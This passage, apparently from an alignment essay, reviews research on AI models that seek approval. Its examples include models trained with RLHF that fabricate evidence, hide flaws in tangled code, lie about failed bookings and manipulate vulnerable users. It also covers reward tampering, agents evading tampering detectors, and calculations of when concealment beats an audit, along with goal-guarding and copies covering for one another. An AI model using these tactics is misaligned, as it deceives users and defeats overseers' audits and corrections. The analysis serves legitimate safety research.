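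*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an often-cited paper, seemed to show models learning to manipulate in practice. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model against a reward model. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using two different reward models. They trained another to write programs, and rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests. 35 freelancers and 10 students judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer or ten for each program. They approved of more outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct.

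| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgments, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

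The question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence than before and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their own tests, which it often passed. One faulty program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its code was clear enough for people to find the error.

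Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the question-answering model had little opportunity to work out the right answer. The training software cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases they no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. In the inequality, *h* was close to one half and *d* was close to zero.

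Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three settings, the one with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. They attribute the original misleading pattern entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test doesn't quite support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but at least one of the other changes must have helped to remove the misleading pattern.

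The critics did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect on that task. In a reply included in the forum version, the original team argues that cutting text short is common when computing power is scarce, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check long documents. The second point is fair, since many raters do work that way, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

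The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, though the programming result is stronger evidence than the other two. The repaired experiment fits the inequality, because the model learned to give correct answers once it could get reward for them.

### When the rater is the user

Williams and colleagues studied more direct feedback, in which the user rates the model with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Each round of training made the model more likely to behave as it had in the best-rated conversations and less likely to behave as it had in the worst-rated ones.

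They tested four situations and first assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style chats, the model encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence. It told a recovering heroin addict that "a small hit" before a restaurant review was a great idea.
- When a booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see, the model claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of booking.
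- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the bad consequences, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the later conversation more highly.
- On political questions, it agreed with the user however extreme the view.

In the therapy setting, they then made only 2% of the users *gameable*, meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. The model received notes about each user's history and character, and it learned to behave badly with the gameable users and well with nearly everyone else. In one example, a chef says his temper is hurting his staff and his marriage. The model offers to help him find the causes of his anger when the notes describe him as independent, but when they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that his wife should be more submissive. In follow-up experiments where half the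 users were gameable, the model could sometimes identify them from small differences in their first messages, though less reliably.

Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will grade it and can use only tactics that work on raters in general. It is unclear how much this protects them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting findings on personalization. One study found that messages tailored to a reader's psychology were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims in a message, a model may not need to know anything about its rater to be persuasive.

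No real person took part in the training, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users gameable. Their result shows what training does when such users exist and doesn't measure how common they are. But even Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. (Carroll was also one of the two lead researchers on the study with simulated users.) *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was excessively flattering.

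### If training penalizes manipulation

Developers can penalize manipulation when they notice it, and a model that expects a penalty has less reason to try. By the inequality above, the rater only has to notice manipulation often enough that honest work is more likely to win approval. The detection rate this requires is low on tasks the model can do well.

But *d* differs between forms of manipulation. If raters catch lies but miss omissions, penalties deter lying but not omission. Williams and colleagues saw a shift of this kind when they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. In one variant, they also trained the model against the conversations GPT-4o-mini had flagged, which is the study's closest equivalent to a penalty.

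The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, though no version was clearly best. In the booking task, they stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. One user was considering a film festival pass but worried that subtitles would be tiring. When the lookup failed, the model trained without vetoes invented dates and a price. The model trained with vetoes agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, which sounds considerate and would be hard for a judge to object to.

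Tests after training may miss the problem too. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the therapy model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference.

### Honesty as a second goal

The fourth premise fails if the model has also learned to care enough about honesty to turn down approval it could get by lying. The agent with mixed motives in the sales-report example likewise made the honest repair unless approval dominated its goals.

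It is uncertain how well this would hold up under training. Williams and colleagues tried to preserve their model's good behaviour by mixing standard safety data into every round. Even when this data made up three-quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, although the model scored better on the benchmarks. But this is a weak test of honesty, because the model was small and the safety data taught it to be helpful and harmless, not to be candid with someone whose approval it could win by lying.

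Whether the model would manipulate its rater also depends on what its honesty covers. If it only avoids false statements, it can still omit a failed test or hide bad code in a long file. A broader rule, to tell the rater whatever she would want to know before judging, would forbid both. But a model can also convince itself that a rule doesn't apply to the case at hand, as Khursheed and colleagues found when their models argued this about the constitution.

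### The goals behind the behaviour

These experiments show what training on feedback can produce, but they don't show that any of the models had approval as a goal. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users' ratings directly determined what the algorithm reinforced, so approval and reward always coincided. A model that sought neither could have produced the same conversations if it had learned a habit of flattering people described as gullible in the notes about them.

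The study by Wen and colleagues is even harder to read as approval-seeking, because the models misled people who had not graded them. A reward model or a pair of tests graded each model during training, and people saw its work only afterwards. A model that wanted its grader's approval would have had no reason to care what those people thought. A simpler explanation is that work that scores well on an imitation of human judgment also tends to please humans.

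Looking inside the models hasn't settled the matter. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize wrong outputs. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* argues that such a failure shows only that a probe built for one task didn't transfer to another, so the model may still represent the difference between correct and wrong outputs internally.

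Even interference with the reward code can have an innocent explanation. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper on reward tampering by Carson Denison and colleagues, reports rare cases in which Claude edited the file that computed its reward. A commenter on a forum post about the paper read the samples and thought most were attempts to fix a bug. The file contained a function that always returned −10, and Claude typically remarked that this looked wrong before changing it.

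## Approval as a rule for choosing actions

An approval-seeker has a motive to manipulate its rater because it chooses actions for their effect on the rater's opinion. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent that also relies on a person's approval but lacks this motive. He calls the person Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano calls Hugh the *overseer* and agents like Arthur *approval-directed*.

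Arthur acts on a prediction of Hugh's rating, so Hugh doesn't have to rate the action himself. "At length" can mean a few hours of ordinary thought, though the phrase matters more when the overseer is idealized.

### Two formulas

Let R(a, H) be the rating that Hugh gives to action a when he is in state H, which covers his beliefs, standards and mood. H₀ is his state before Arthur acts, and H₁(a) is his state after Arthur has done a. The two rules are:

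- **Approval-directed:** choose the a that maximizes E[R(a, H₀)]
- **Maximizing approval received:** choose the a that maximizes E[R(a, H₁(a))]

In the first formula, the action affects Hugh's rating only as the thing he judges. In the second, it also affects Hugh's state when he judges it, so Arthur can raise the rating by changing Hugh.

Suppose Arthur can either repair an invoice program properly, or do half the repair and send Hugh a memo arguing that small errors in invoices don't matter. Suppose also that Hugh, by his current standards, would rate the proper repair 0.8 and the half repair with the memo 0.2. The memo is persuasive, so after reading it he would rate the half repair 0.9. The proper repair wouldn't change his standards, so he would still rate it 0.8 afterwards. Under the first rule, Arthur compares 0.8 with 0.2 and does the proper repair. Under the second, it compares 0.8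 with 0.9, so it does half the repair and sends the memo.

The first rule doesn't correct mistakes that Hugh would make anyway. If a description of a bad action would mislead him as he is now, the action still gets a high estimate.

Arthur's behavior also depends on where its predictions come from. In one version of the design, Hugh can later rate any action that Arthur could have taken at an earlier step, and Arthur learns to predict these ratings. Christiano argues that Arthur still wouldn't try to manipulate Hugh, but he notes that the predictions depend on what Arthur expects itself to do, since that affects what Hugh does later. This leaves a gap in the argument. If Arthur expects to send the memo, it expects that Hugh will have read it before entering the ratings and will rate sending it highly. Arthur then sends the memo, as it expected to. The first formula fully describes Arthur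 only if the ratings it predicts come from a Hugh whom its action hasn't influenced.

### Weak overseers and careless ones

Christiano accepts that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of Arthur's decisions, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, Arthur would pass over a winning move if Hugh couldn't see the point of it. But Hugh only has to recognize a good move, which is often easier than finding one, and he can use other AI systems to help him judge. Christiano hoped to raise the limit over time by starting with simple agents and overseers and improving both together.

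In return, he expects the design to "fail gracefully". Suppose Hugh is apathetic and would barely look at actions before rating them. Arthur would then work carelessly, and Hugh would soon notice, unless he had also approved of hiding the problem. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it with all its ability and have a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it.

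Christiano makes a similar argument about errors in Arthur's understanding of Hugh. Even with a vague understanding of people, Arthur can predict that Hugh would disapprove of an action that killed him and would approve of being asked what to do. An agent that predicts these correctly can learn what else Hugh would approve of.

The argument is most convincing for small errors in familiar situations. It is weaker when Arthur compares an enormous number of actions, many unlike anything a person has rated, because Arthur may have misjudged the action with the highest estimate. Christiano also allows for an exception, though he considers it unlikely. If the developers accidentally specified a different overseer with aims of its own, that overseer would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, to keep him from noticing the mistake and fixing it.

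### The bridge

Even an attentive and well-informed Hugh can cause bad decisions if he uses the rating scale badly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also thinks Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing is very likely to get the 1, so Arthur crosses.

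Hugh could instead rate actions by how much is at stake. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1, a collapse is worth 0, and a collapse is 1,000 times as bad as the time lost on a detour. The detour then gets a rating of 0.999 (1 − 1/1,000), whatever condition the bridge is in.

| How Hugh rates | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best action 1, others 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
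| Best action 1, others 0 | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By the stakes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By the stakes | Detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Arthur now takes the detour. If a collapse were only 50 times as bad as the delay, the detour would get 0.98 and Arthur would still cross, which is a reasonable choice when the stakes are that low.

Hugh could also mark Arthur down for taking a risk that was foolish on the evidence Arthur had, even when Hugh knows that the bridge is sound, but he would need to understand which possibilities Arthur was considering. In this example, Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings accurately, but the ratings omit how bad the worst outcome is. The example involves no manipulation or deception.

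### Decoupled approval

Christiano later described a way to train such an agent with existing methods. The agent usually carries out the action it proposes, but occasionally a human operator reviews a description of the action instead and scores it from −1 to 1. Training uses only these scores. The action hasn't happened yet when the operator scores it, so its effects can't change the score, although its description can still influence the operator.

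Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed a method that achieves something similar without making anyone wait for a review. The method, *decoupled approval*, separates the action that the agent takes from the action that the supervisor rates:

1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy. It also independently draws a second action k, the *query*, from the same policy.
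3. It carries out a.
4. The supervisor rates k, which may be a different action.
5. The algorithm makes k more or less likely, in proportion to the rating that the agent receives.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which deserves a rating of 1, or to press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. If the supervisor rates the action the agent took, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10. With decoupled approval, the agent presses the button half the time, whichever action the supervisor is asked to rate. This adds an average of 5 to both ratings, so working earns 6 and pressing the button earns 5, which preserves the one-point difference between the ratings they deserve.

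The general proof works in the same way. In the policy-gradient version, the update is proportional to

(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s),

where δ is the true approval, c is the amount that tampering adds, and the last term is the direction that makes the query more likely. Since c depends on the action taken and not on the query, and the last term averages to zero, c drops out of the expected update.

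A second version uses Q-learning. It stores an estimate of the approval for each action and moves the estimate for k, the action the agent asks about, toward the rating it receives. The agent asks about some actions more often than others, so the algorithm updates the estimates for those actions in smaller steps. Without this correction, the agent can still end up tampering.

Uesato and colleagues tested both versions in a 3D simulation where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The distance between two movable blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing a block. The approval comes from a network the researchers had already trained on secure rewards, because real people would have had to give far too many ratings.

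| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
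| Secure rewards that the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement appeared even without decoupling. The approval agents that lacked it were already *myopic*, meaning they chose each action for its immediate approval and ignored later feedback. They didn't go looking for the blocks, but they threw a block if they came across one on the way to an apple. Decoupling made this less common. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental.

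Penalizing tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. It moved each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The figures average only two training runs per agent, and the approval was accurate by design. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the rating of every query equally. This is plausible for a button but not for persuasion, since Arthur's memo would raise Hugh's rating of half repairs in particular. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises the feedback on itself, and they admit that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method can still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions. Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because she has to judge actions whose results she will never see.

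### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

A myopic agent needs some other source of foresight, or it will never start a task that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that the overseer should supply it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training proceeds like this:

1. The agent takes a step, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
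2. The overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually happens later.
3. The algorithm adds this estimate, r^A, to any immediate reward, r^I, and adjusts the agent's tendency to take that step.
4. No reward from later steps flows back to this one.

So at step i, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the return, which includes all later rewards, while MONA maximizes only r^I_i + r^A_i.

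MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent takes one step to set up an undeserved reward at a later step. The researchers use the causal-path test described earlier to prove that ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward. MONA leaves an incentive to control only the current state and its two rewards.

One of those rewards is the approval itself. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate a human rater into thinking that its current action will turn out well. MONA removes the incentive to spend ten steps making Hugh more receptive, but not the incentive to write one misleading summary or to be sycophantic within a single reply.

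The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, and both methods received the same feedback in the main comparison. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

In one MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. The model got credit for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and for code that passed its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests and code that did little more than pass them. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, so its starting point was artificial.

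**Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's, although the figures were identical. With MONA, it scored about 70%, the best score possible without nationality.

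A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention it before this training. They once reversed the penalty by accident, so that mentions earned reward, and the model still hid the nationality.

In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can score twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

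A further experiment with the loans shows why the overseer mustn't see the outcome. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval, in place of the overseer's estimate. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because the hidden signal improved the copy's decisions. Approval has to depend on whether a step *looks* good to the overseer, because an overseer who waits for the final result and passes the reward back recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

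### What MONA costs

MONA limits an AI's capability in the same way that Christiano accepted for Arthur. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder and understood only later that it was brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo this move, since an overseer wouldn't have approved of it in advance.

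If the approval perfectly matches the value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. If it matches the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both results concern the reward as specified and assume that training works perfectly. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they expect that in practice the method will often produce an agent that looks worse than an ordinary one, because it doesn't maximize the total reward. The method is worth using only if the reward can't be trusted. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

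It is still unclear how much performance MONA loses with a realistic overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval in the grid world with approval from two small classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. In data from the original experiments, agents given ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never hacked it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked the reward but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

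The run behind this large apparent loss had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath attributes the failures to too little training and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most of the results also come from a single run per setting. They don't establish how much learned approval reduces performance or whether it is safe. In a comment on their blog post, one of the original researchers said that the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would continue this research.

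### Searching for Hugh's mistakes

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to designs in which an agent optimizes someone's evaluation. Such an agent has a reason to search for anything that gets a high evaluation, including inputs that fool the evaluator. Some of the actions Arthur could consider will exploit a mistake that Hugh would make today, so Arthur can fool Hugh without changing him.

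This problem gets worse as Arthur considers more actions. Suppose one action in a million would fool Hugh into giving a rating of 1, and the best honest action would get 0.9. If Arthur considers 1,000 actions at random, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that fools him. If it considers ten million, the chance is above 99.99%. An agent that simulated Hugh's reaction to every possible message would almost certainly find one that overwhelmed his judgment.

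One reply is that Arthur compares single actions, which offer less room for trickery than long plans. Another is that an action whose description confuses Hugh won't necessarily do any harm when Arthur carries it out, though harmless nonsense would still be a poor result for an agent meant to be useful. Christiano's main reply is to make the overseer smarter than the process that proposes actions. In his scheme, *iterated amplification*, a person works with several AI assistants so that together they can judge better than the person alone. Developers then train a new agent with this stronger overseer, use copies of that agent as the next assistants, and repeat.

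He also suggests making Arthur approval-directed on the inside. Arthur might have to reason towards goals to predict Hugh's ratings, and that reasoning could include a search for actions that Hugh misjudges. But Arthur could choose each step of its reasoning by the same rule as its actions, making a calculation only because Hugh would approve of making it. Hugh wouldn't approve of such a search, so Arthur wouldn't conduct one. A computer can't consult a model of Hugh before every low-level operation, so at that level Arthur would simply follow its program.

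This would answer Turner if someone could build it, but it replaces much of the difficulty with less familiar problems. Hugh would have to judge steps of reasoning, which may be harder to understand than the actions they lead to. A large neural network also doesn't divide its computation into steps that a person could rate. Christiano later listed this as an open problem, because standard training adjusts a network's internal workings to improve its outputs, regardless of whether Hugh would approve of those workings.

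Turner's alternative is a model that cares about the work itself and doesn't treat anyone's evaluation as its target. Such a model would have no reason to exploit Hugh's mistakes. But it would need the right goal from the start, and Christiano designed Arthur partly to avoid that requirement.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, defends part of Christiano's idea. He doubts that the algorithms for iterated amplification, the scheme meant to implement it, would work very well. But he thinks an *act-based* agent, one that does what its user would want now instead of pursuing a distant goal for the user, is worth building even without them. His model for this is human motivation. People often want to act in ways that those they admire would approve of, even when nobody is watching, and few try to get that approval by drugging or brainwashing those people.

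This makes the motive seem less strange, though the same behaviour has other possible explanations. People may avoid tricking their friends because a friend who found out would turn against them, and a very capable AI might have less to fear. People also seek approval from whole communities, so a model with a similar motive might come to care about the approval of other AI systems instead of Hugh's. Without a stronger overseer, the model's abilities are still limited by Hugh's own judgment.

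### From the rule to a trained model

Christiano's rule describes how an agent chooses actions, whereas decoupled approval and MONA change which behaviour training strengthens. A model trained with either method might not follow the rule. Christiano at first doubted that a search over models with unknown inner workings could select for approval-directed agents, but he later thought that ordinary training by gradient descent probably could.

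Farquhar and colleagues say in their blog post that MONA offers no guarantees. The steps that look best to people might happen to lead to a multi-step reward hack. A model might also develop goals of its own, reason about them, and choose a single step that commits its later actions to those goals. Training wouldn't reward that step, but it might still favour the kind of model that would take it. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether a model that had no incentive to tamper during training might tamper elsewhere.

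It can also be hard to tell an approval-directed model from an approval-seeker. Suppose Hugh always reviews proposals before the model acts on them. Both models then propose the proper repair, because Hugh, not having read the memo, prefers that repair by 0.8 to 0.2. They get the same ratings, so training doesn't favour either one. If users rate the results instead after release, the approval-directed model still chooses the proper repair, but the approval-seeker sends the memo.

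Developers could reveal the difference earlier by letting Hugh read the memo before he gives his rating. But he would then rate the half repair 0.9, and training would reward the approval-seeker for sending the memo. Developers could instead let Hugh read the memo and have someone who hasn't read it set the score. A model that wanted Hugh's approval would then lose reward by sending the memo. A model that wanted the approval of whoever sets the score, and knew who that was, would still propose the proper repair.

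## Whether the approval must last after the episode ends

If Arthur sends Hugh the memo, Hugh's approval may not last. A month later, small errors in the invoices may have lost him a customer, and he may decide that the partial repair was bad after all. An approval-seeker that sent the memo has reason to care about this only if it wants Hugh to keep approving after he has rated the work.

Suppose a rater grades the work at time g, and T is the latest time that the model cares about. Its goal could be any of these:

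- **Approval at grading:** she approves at g, and what she thinks later is irrelevant.
- **Approval never withdrawn:** she approves at g and doesn't turn against the work at any time up to T.
- **Approval summed over time:** the model maximizes A_g + A_{g+1} + … + A_T, where A_t is 1 if she approves at time t and 0 if she doesn't.

People's opinions of an AI's work do change in this way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude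 had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The study could only analyse single transcripts, so it couldn't measure how often a thumbs-up turned into regret.

### A lasting opinion as an outcome

If a model's goal is approval at grading, what Ruth, the rater of invoice repairs, thinks after she has decided doesn't matter to that goal. The model has no reason to delete a log file that will expose a bad repair next week. If its goal is that she never withdraw her approval, it does have a reason to delete the file, and auditors and colleagues who might talk to her also become threats to its goal. Ruth's continued approval in December is a state of the world, just as the invoices being correct in December is. An agent can plan for either one, and money, access and control over what people read would help with both.

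Carlsmith distinguishes reward-on-the-episode seekers from models that want to maximize their reward over all time. He counts a model of the second kind as a schemer if that goal leads it to game its training to get power later. He thinks people move too quickly from "the model wants what training rewards" to "the model wants as much of it as possible forever". He doesn't discuss how long approval has to last, but the same reasoning applies.

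The two lasting goals call for different behaviour. Ruth can't withdraw her approval of a repair she has forgotten, so the second goal would be satisfied if nobody mentioned the repair again. A model that sums approval over time gains nothing more once she forgets the repair, so it would have reason to keep her looking at it and liking it, and to seek more raters if its goal covers them.

Neither model can do much once its episode is over, so it has to make arrangements beforehand or rely on later copies of itself. It might, for example, write code that is hard to audit or recommend that the company keep its logs for only a week.

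A developer can also extend the first goal further into the future by grading later. Suppose the company gives a provisional rating immediately and revises it over six months as the consequences become clear. Training then favours work with a high final rating, and even a model whose only goal is a high rating must take into account everything that could affect the last revision.

### The audit

In the sales-report example, concealing the defect won approval with probability 0.9 and the honest partial repair with probability 0.7. A model whose goal is approval that is never withdrawn also has to account for the later audit.

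Let q be the probability that the audit exposes the concealment. Assume that the rater always withdraws her approval if it does. Assume also that she never withdraws her approval of the honest repair, because the model told her what was still wrong. Concealment then wins lasting approval with probability 0.9(1 − q), and it beats the honest repair when

0.9(1 − q) > 0.7, or q < 2/9 ≈ 0.22.

| Chance of exposure, q | Lasting approval from concealment | Lasting approval from honest repair | Better choice |
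| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.7 | Honest repair |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.7 | Honest repair |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.7 | Concealment |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Concealment |

With the original 60% chance of exposure, the model makes the honest repair, as an outcome-directed agent would. But if the model knows which totals the auditors check, it can lower q by making those totals consistent and leaving the error elsewhere. If this cuts q to 0.1, concealment is the better choice again, at 0.81.

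A model that interferes with an audit may be caught. Suppose this happens with probability s, and the rater then disapproves for good. Concealment now wins lasting approval with probability 0.81(1 − s), which is more than 0.7 only if s is below about 0.14. So the model stays honest if the company is good at catching interference, even when the interference would otherwise have worked. Wanting lasting approval gives a model a reason to be honest only while exposure is likely and the model can't make it less likely without getting caught. More capable models will probably be better at reducing the chance of exposure without getting caught.

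A model that sums approval over time can also gain by delaying the audit. Suppose the rater looks at the report once a month for a year, and her first judgment stands unless the audit changes it. If the audit comes after her seventh look and exposes the defect with probability 0.6, concealment earns 0.9 × (7 + 0.4 × 5) = 8.1 months of approval on average, while the honest repair earns 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. If the audit comes after the eighth look, concealment earns 0.9 × (8 + 0.4 × 4) = 8.64, more than the repair, even though the audit is no less likely to expose the defect.

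### On-episode and beyond-episode goals

The calculation doesn't show how far into the future a trained model's goal would extend. The closest estimates are for reward-seekers. A 2026 forum post distinguishes *on-episode* reward-seekers, which seek only the reward that reinforces their current actions, from *beyond-episode* reward-seekers, which seek reward for some larger "self", such as all copies with the same weights. The post describes the beyond-episode kind as much more dangerous, since the copies would probably cooperate and might hide their behaviour to stay deployed.

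Models may start out with this larger sense of self. Their training text usually refers to an AI in the singular, by its model name, and developers may then train the model to keep the same character in every conversation. The post offers one transcript as weak evidence. Researchers asked a model they had deliberately made to exploit faulty grading to write instructions for a classifier to detect such behaviour. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without anyone noticing, although nobody was going to apply the classifier to that episode.

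When episodes interact, however, training can penalize a beyond-episode seeker. If developers separately reward a model for confessing that it cheated on an earlier task, a beyond-episode seeker may stay silent to keep them from closing the loophole, and so score badly on the confession. Similarly, if several copies work on one program and each has its own score, a copy that neglects its own part to help the others loses reward. Training then either narrows the model's goal to the current episode or teaches it to *goal-guard*, which means behaving like an on-episode seeker during training so that training doesn't change its goal.

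According to the post, current training puts little of this pressure on models, but the pressure is likely to grow as developers train groups of agents together. The post also suggests that a small weight update could turn one kind of seeker into the other, because both seek reward and differ only in whose reward they count. However, a goal-guarding model is more likely to pass a developer's inspection, because an on-episode seeker gains nothing from being deployed.

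If a model deployed in the near future is a reward-seeker, the post tentatively gives a 55% chance that it is an on-episode seeker, 25% that it is a beyond-episode seeker that goal-guards, and 20% that it is a beyond-episode seeker that doesn't. These figures are one person's judgment. They favour the on-episode kind mainly because near-future models probably won't goal-guard well and their sense of self seems easy to change.

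Only some of these arguments apply to approval. A reward normally doesn't change after the training algorithm has used it, so a reward-seeker whose goal extends beyond the episode has to care about reward in other episodes. But a rater can change her mind about the same repair years later, so an approval-seeker can care about approval after the episode ends while caring only about the work it did in that episode. The argument about the model's sense of self doesn't apply to this kind of goal.

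That argument does matter if the model wants approval for other copies' work. Suppose the company asks a copy of the model to audit the sales report. Redwood Research expects an on-episode reward-seeker to expose a copy's misbehaviour, because covering for the copy would risk its own reward and gain it nothing. An approval-seeker that cares only about its own work should flag the defect for the same reason. If it wants raters to approve of every copy's work, it has a motive to pass the report despite the defect.

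The argument about interaction applies more directly. Suppose Ruth rates a repair and later rates the model's confession about it. A model that wants her to keep approving of the repair has a reason to leave things out of the confession, and it gets a worse rating for the confession if it does. The argument works only if training includes such conflicts. If Ruth never hears about a repair again after rating it, all three approval goals earn the same ratings. The point about small weight updates also applies, since the three goals differ only in how long the approval has to last.

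By default, a model that wants approval may also care about a longer period than one that wants reward. People who want to be well thought of rarely want it only briefly, and models learn what approval is from people's writing. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that 55% of approval-seekers would care only about the current episode.

### Honest tests

If a model wants reward only on the current episode, developers may be able to detect this by offering it reward. Carlsmith, following Holden Karnofsky, calls this an *honest test*. The developers might give the model control over every part of the process that assigns its reward, or put it in an episode where dishonest behaviour really does earn a high reward, and tell it that they have done so. Unlike a staged chance to escape, the test doesn't try to trick the model. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should take the reward, since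 it doesn't care what the developers do to it afterwards.

The model has to believe the offer, and Redwood Research doubts that it would by default. The model can't rule out that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train the behaviour away. If they do train against the results, the model may learn to distrust the next test. Carlsmith adds that the model may learn to tamper only when it expects nobody to find out.

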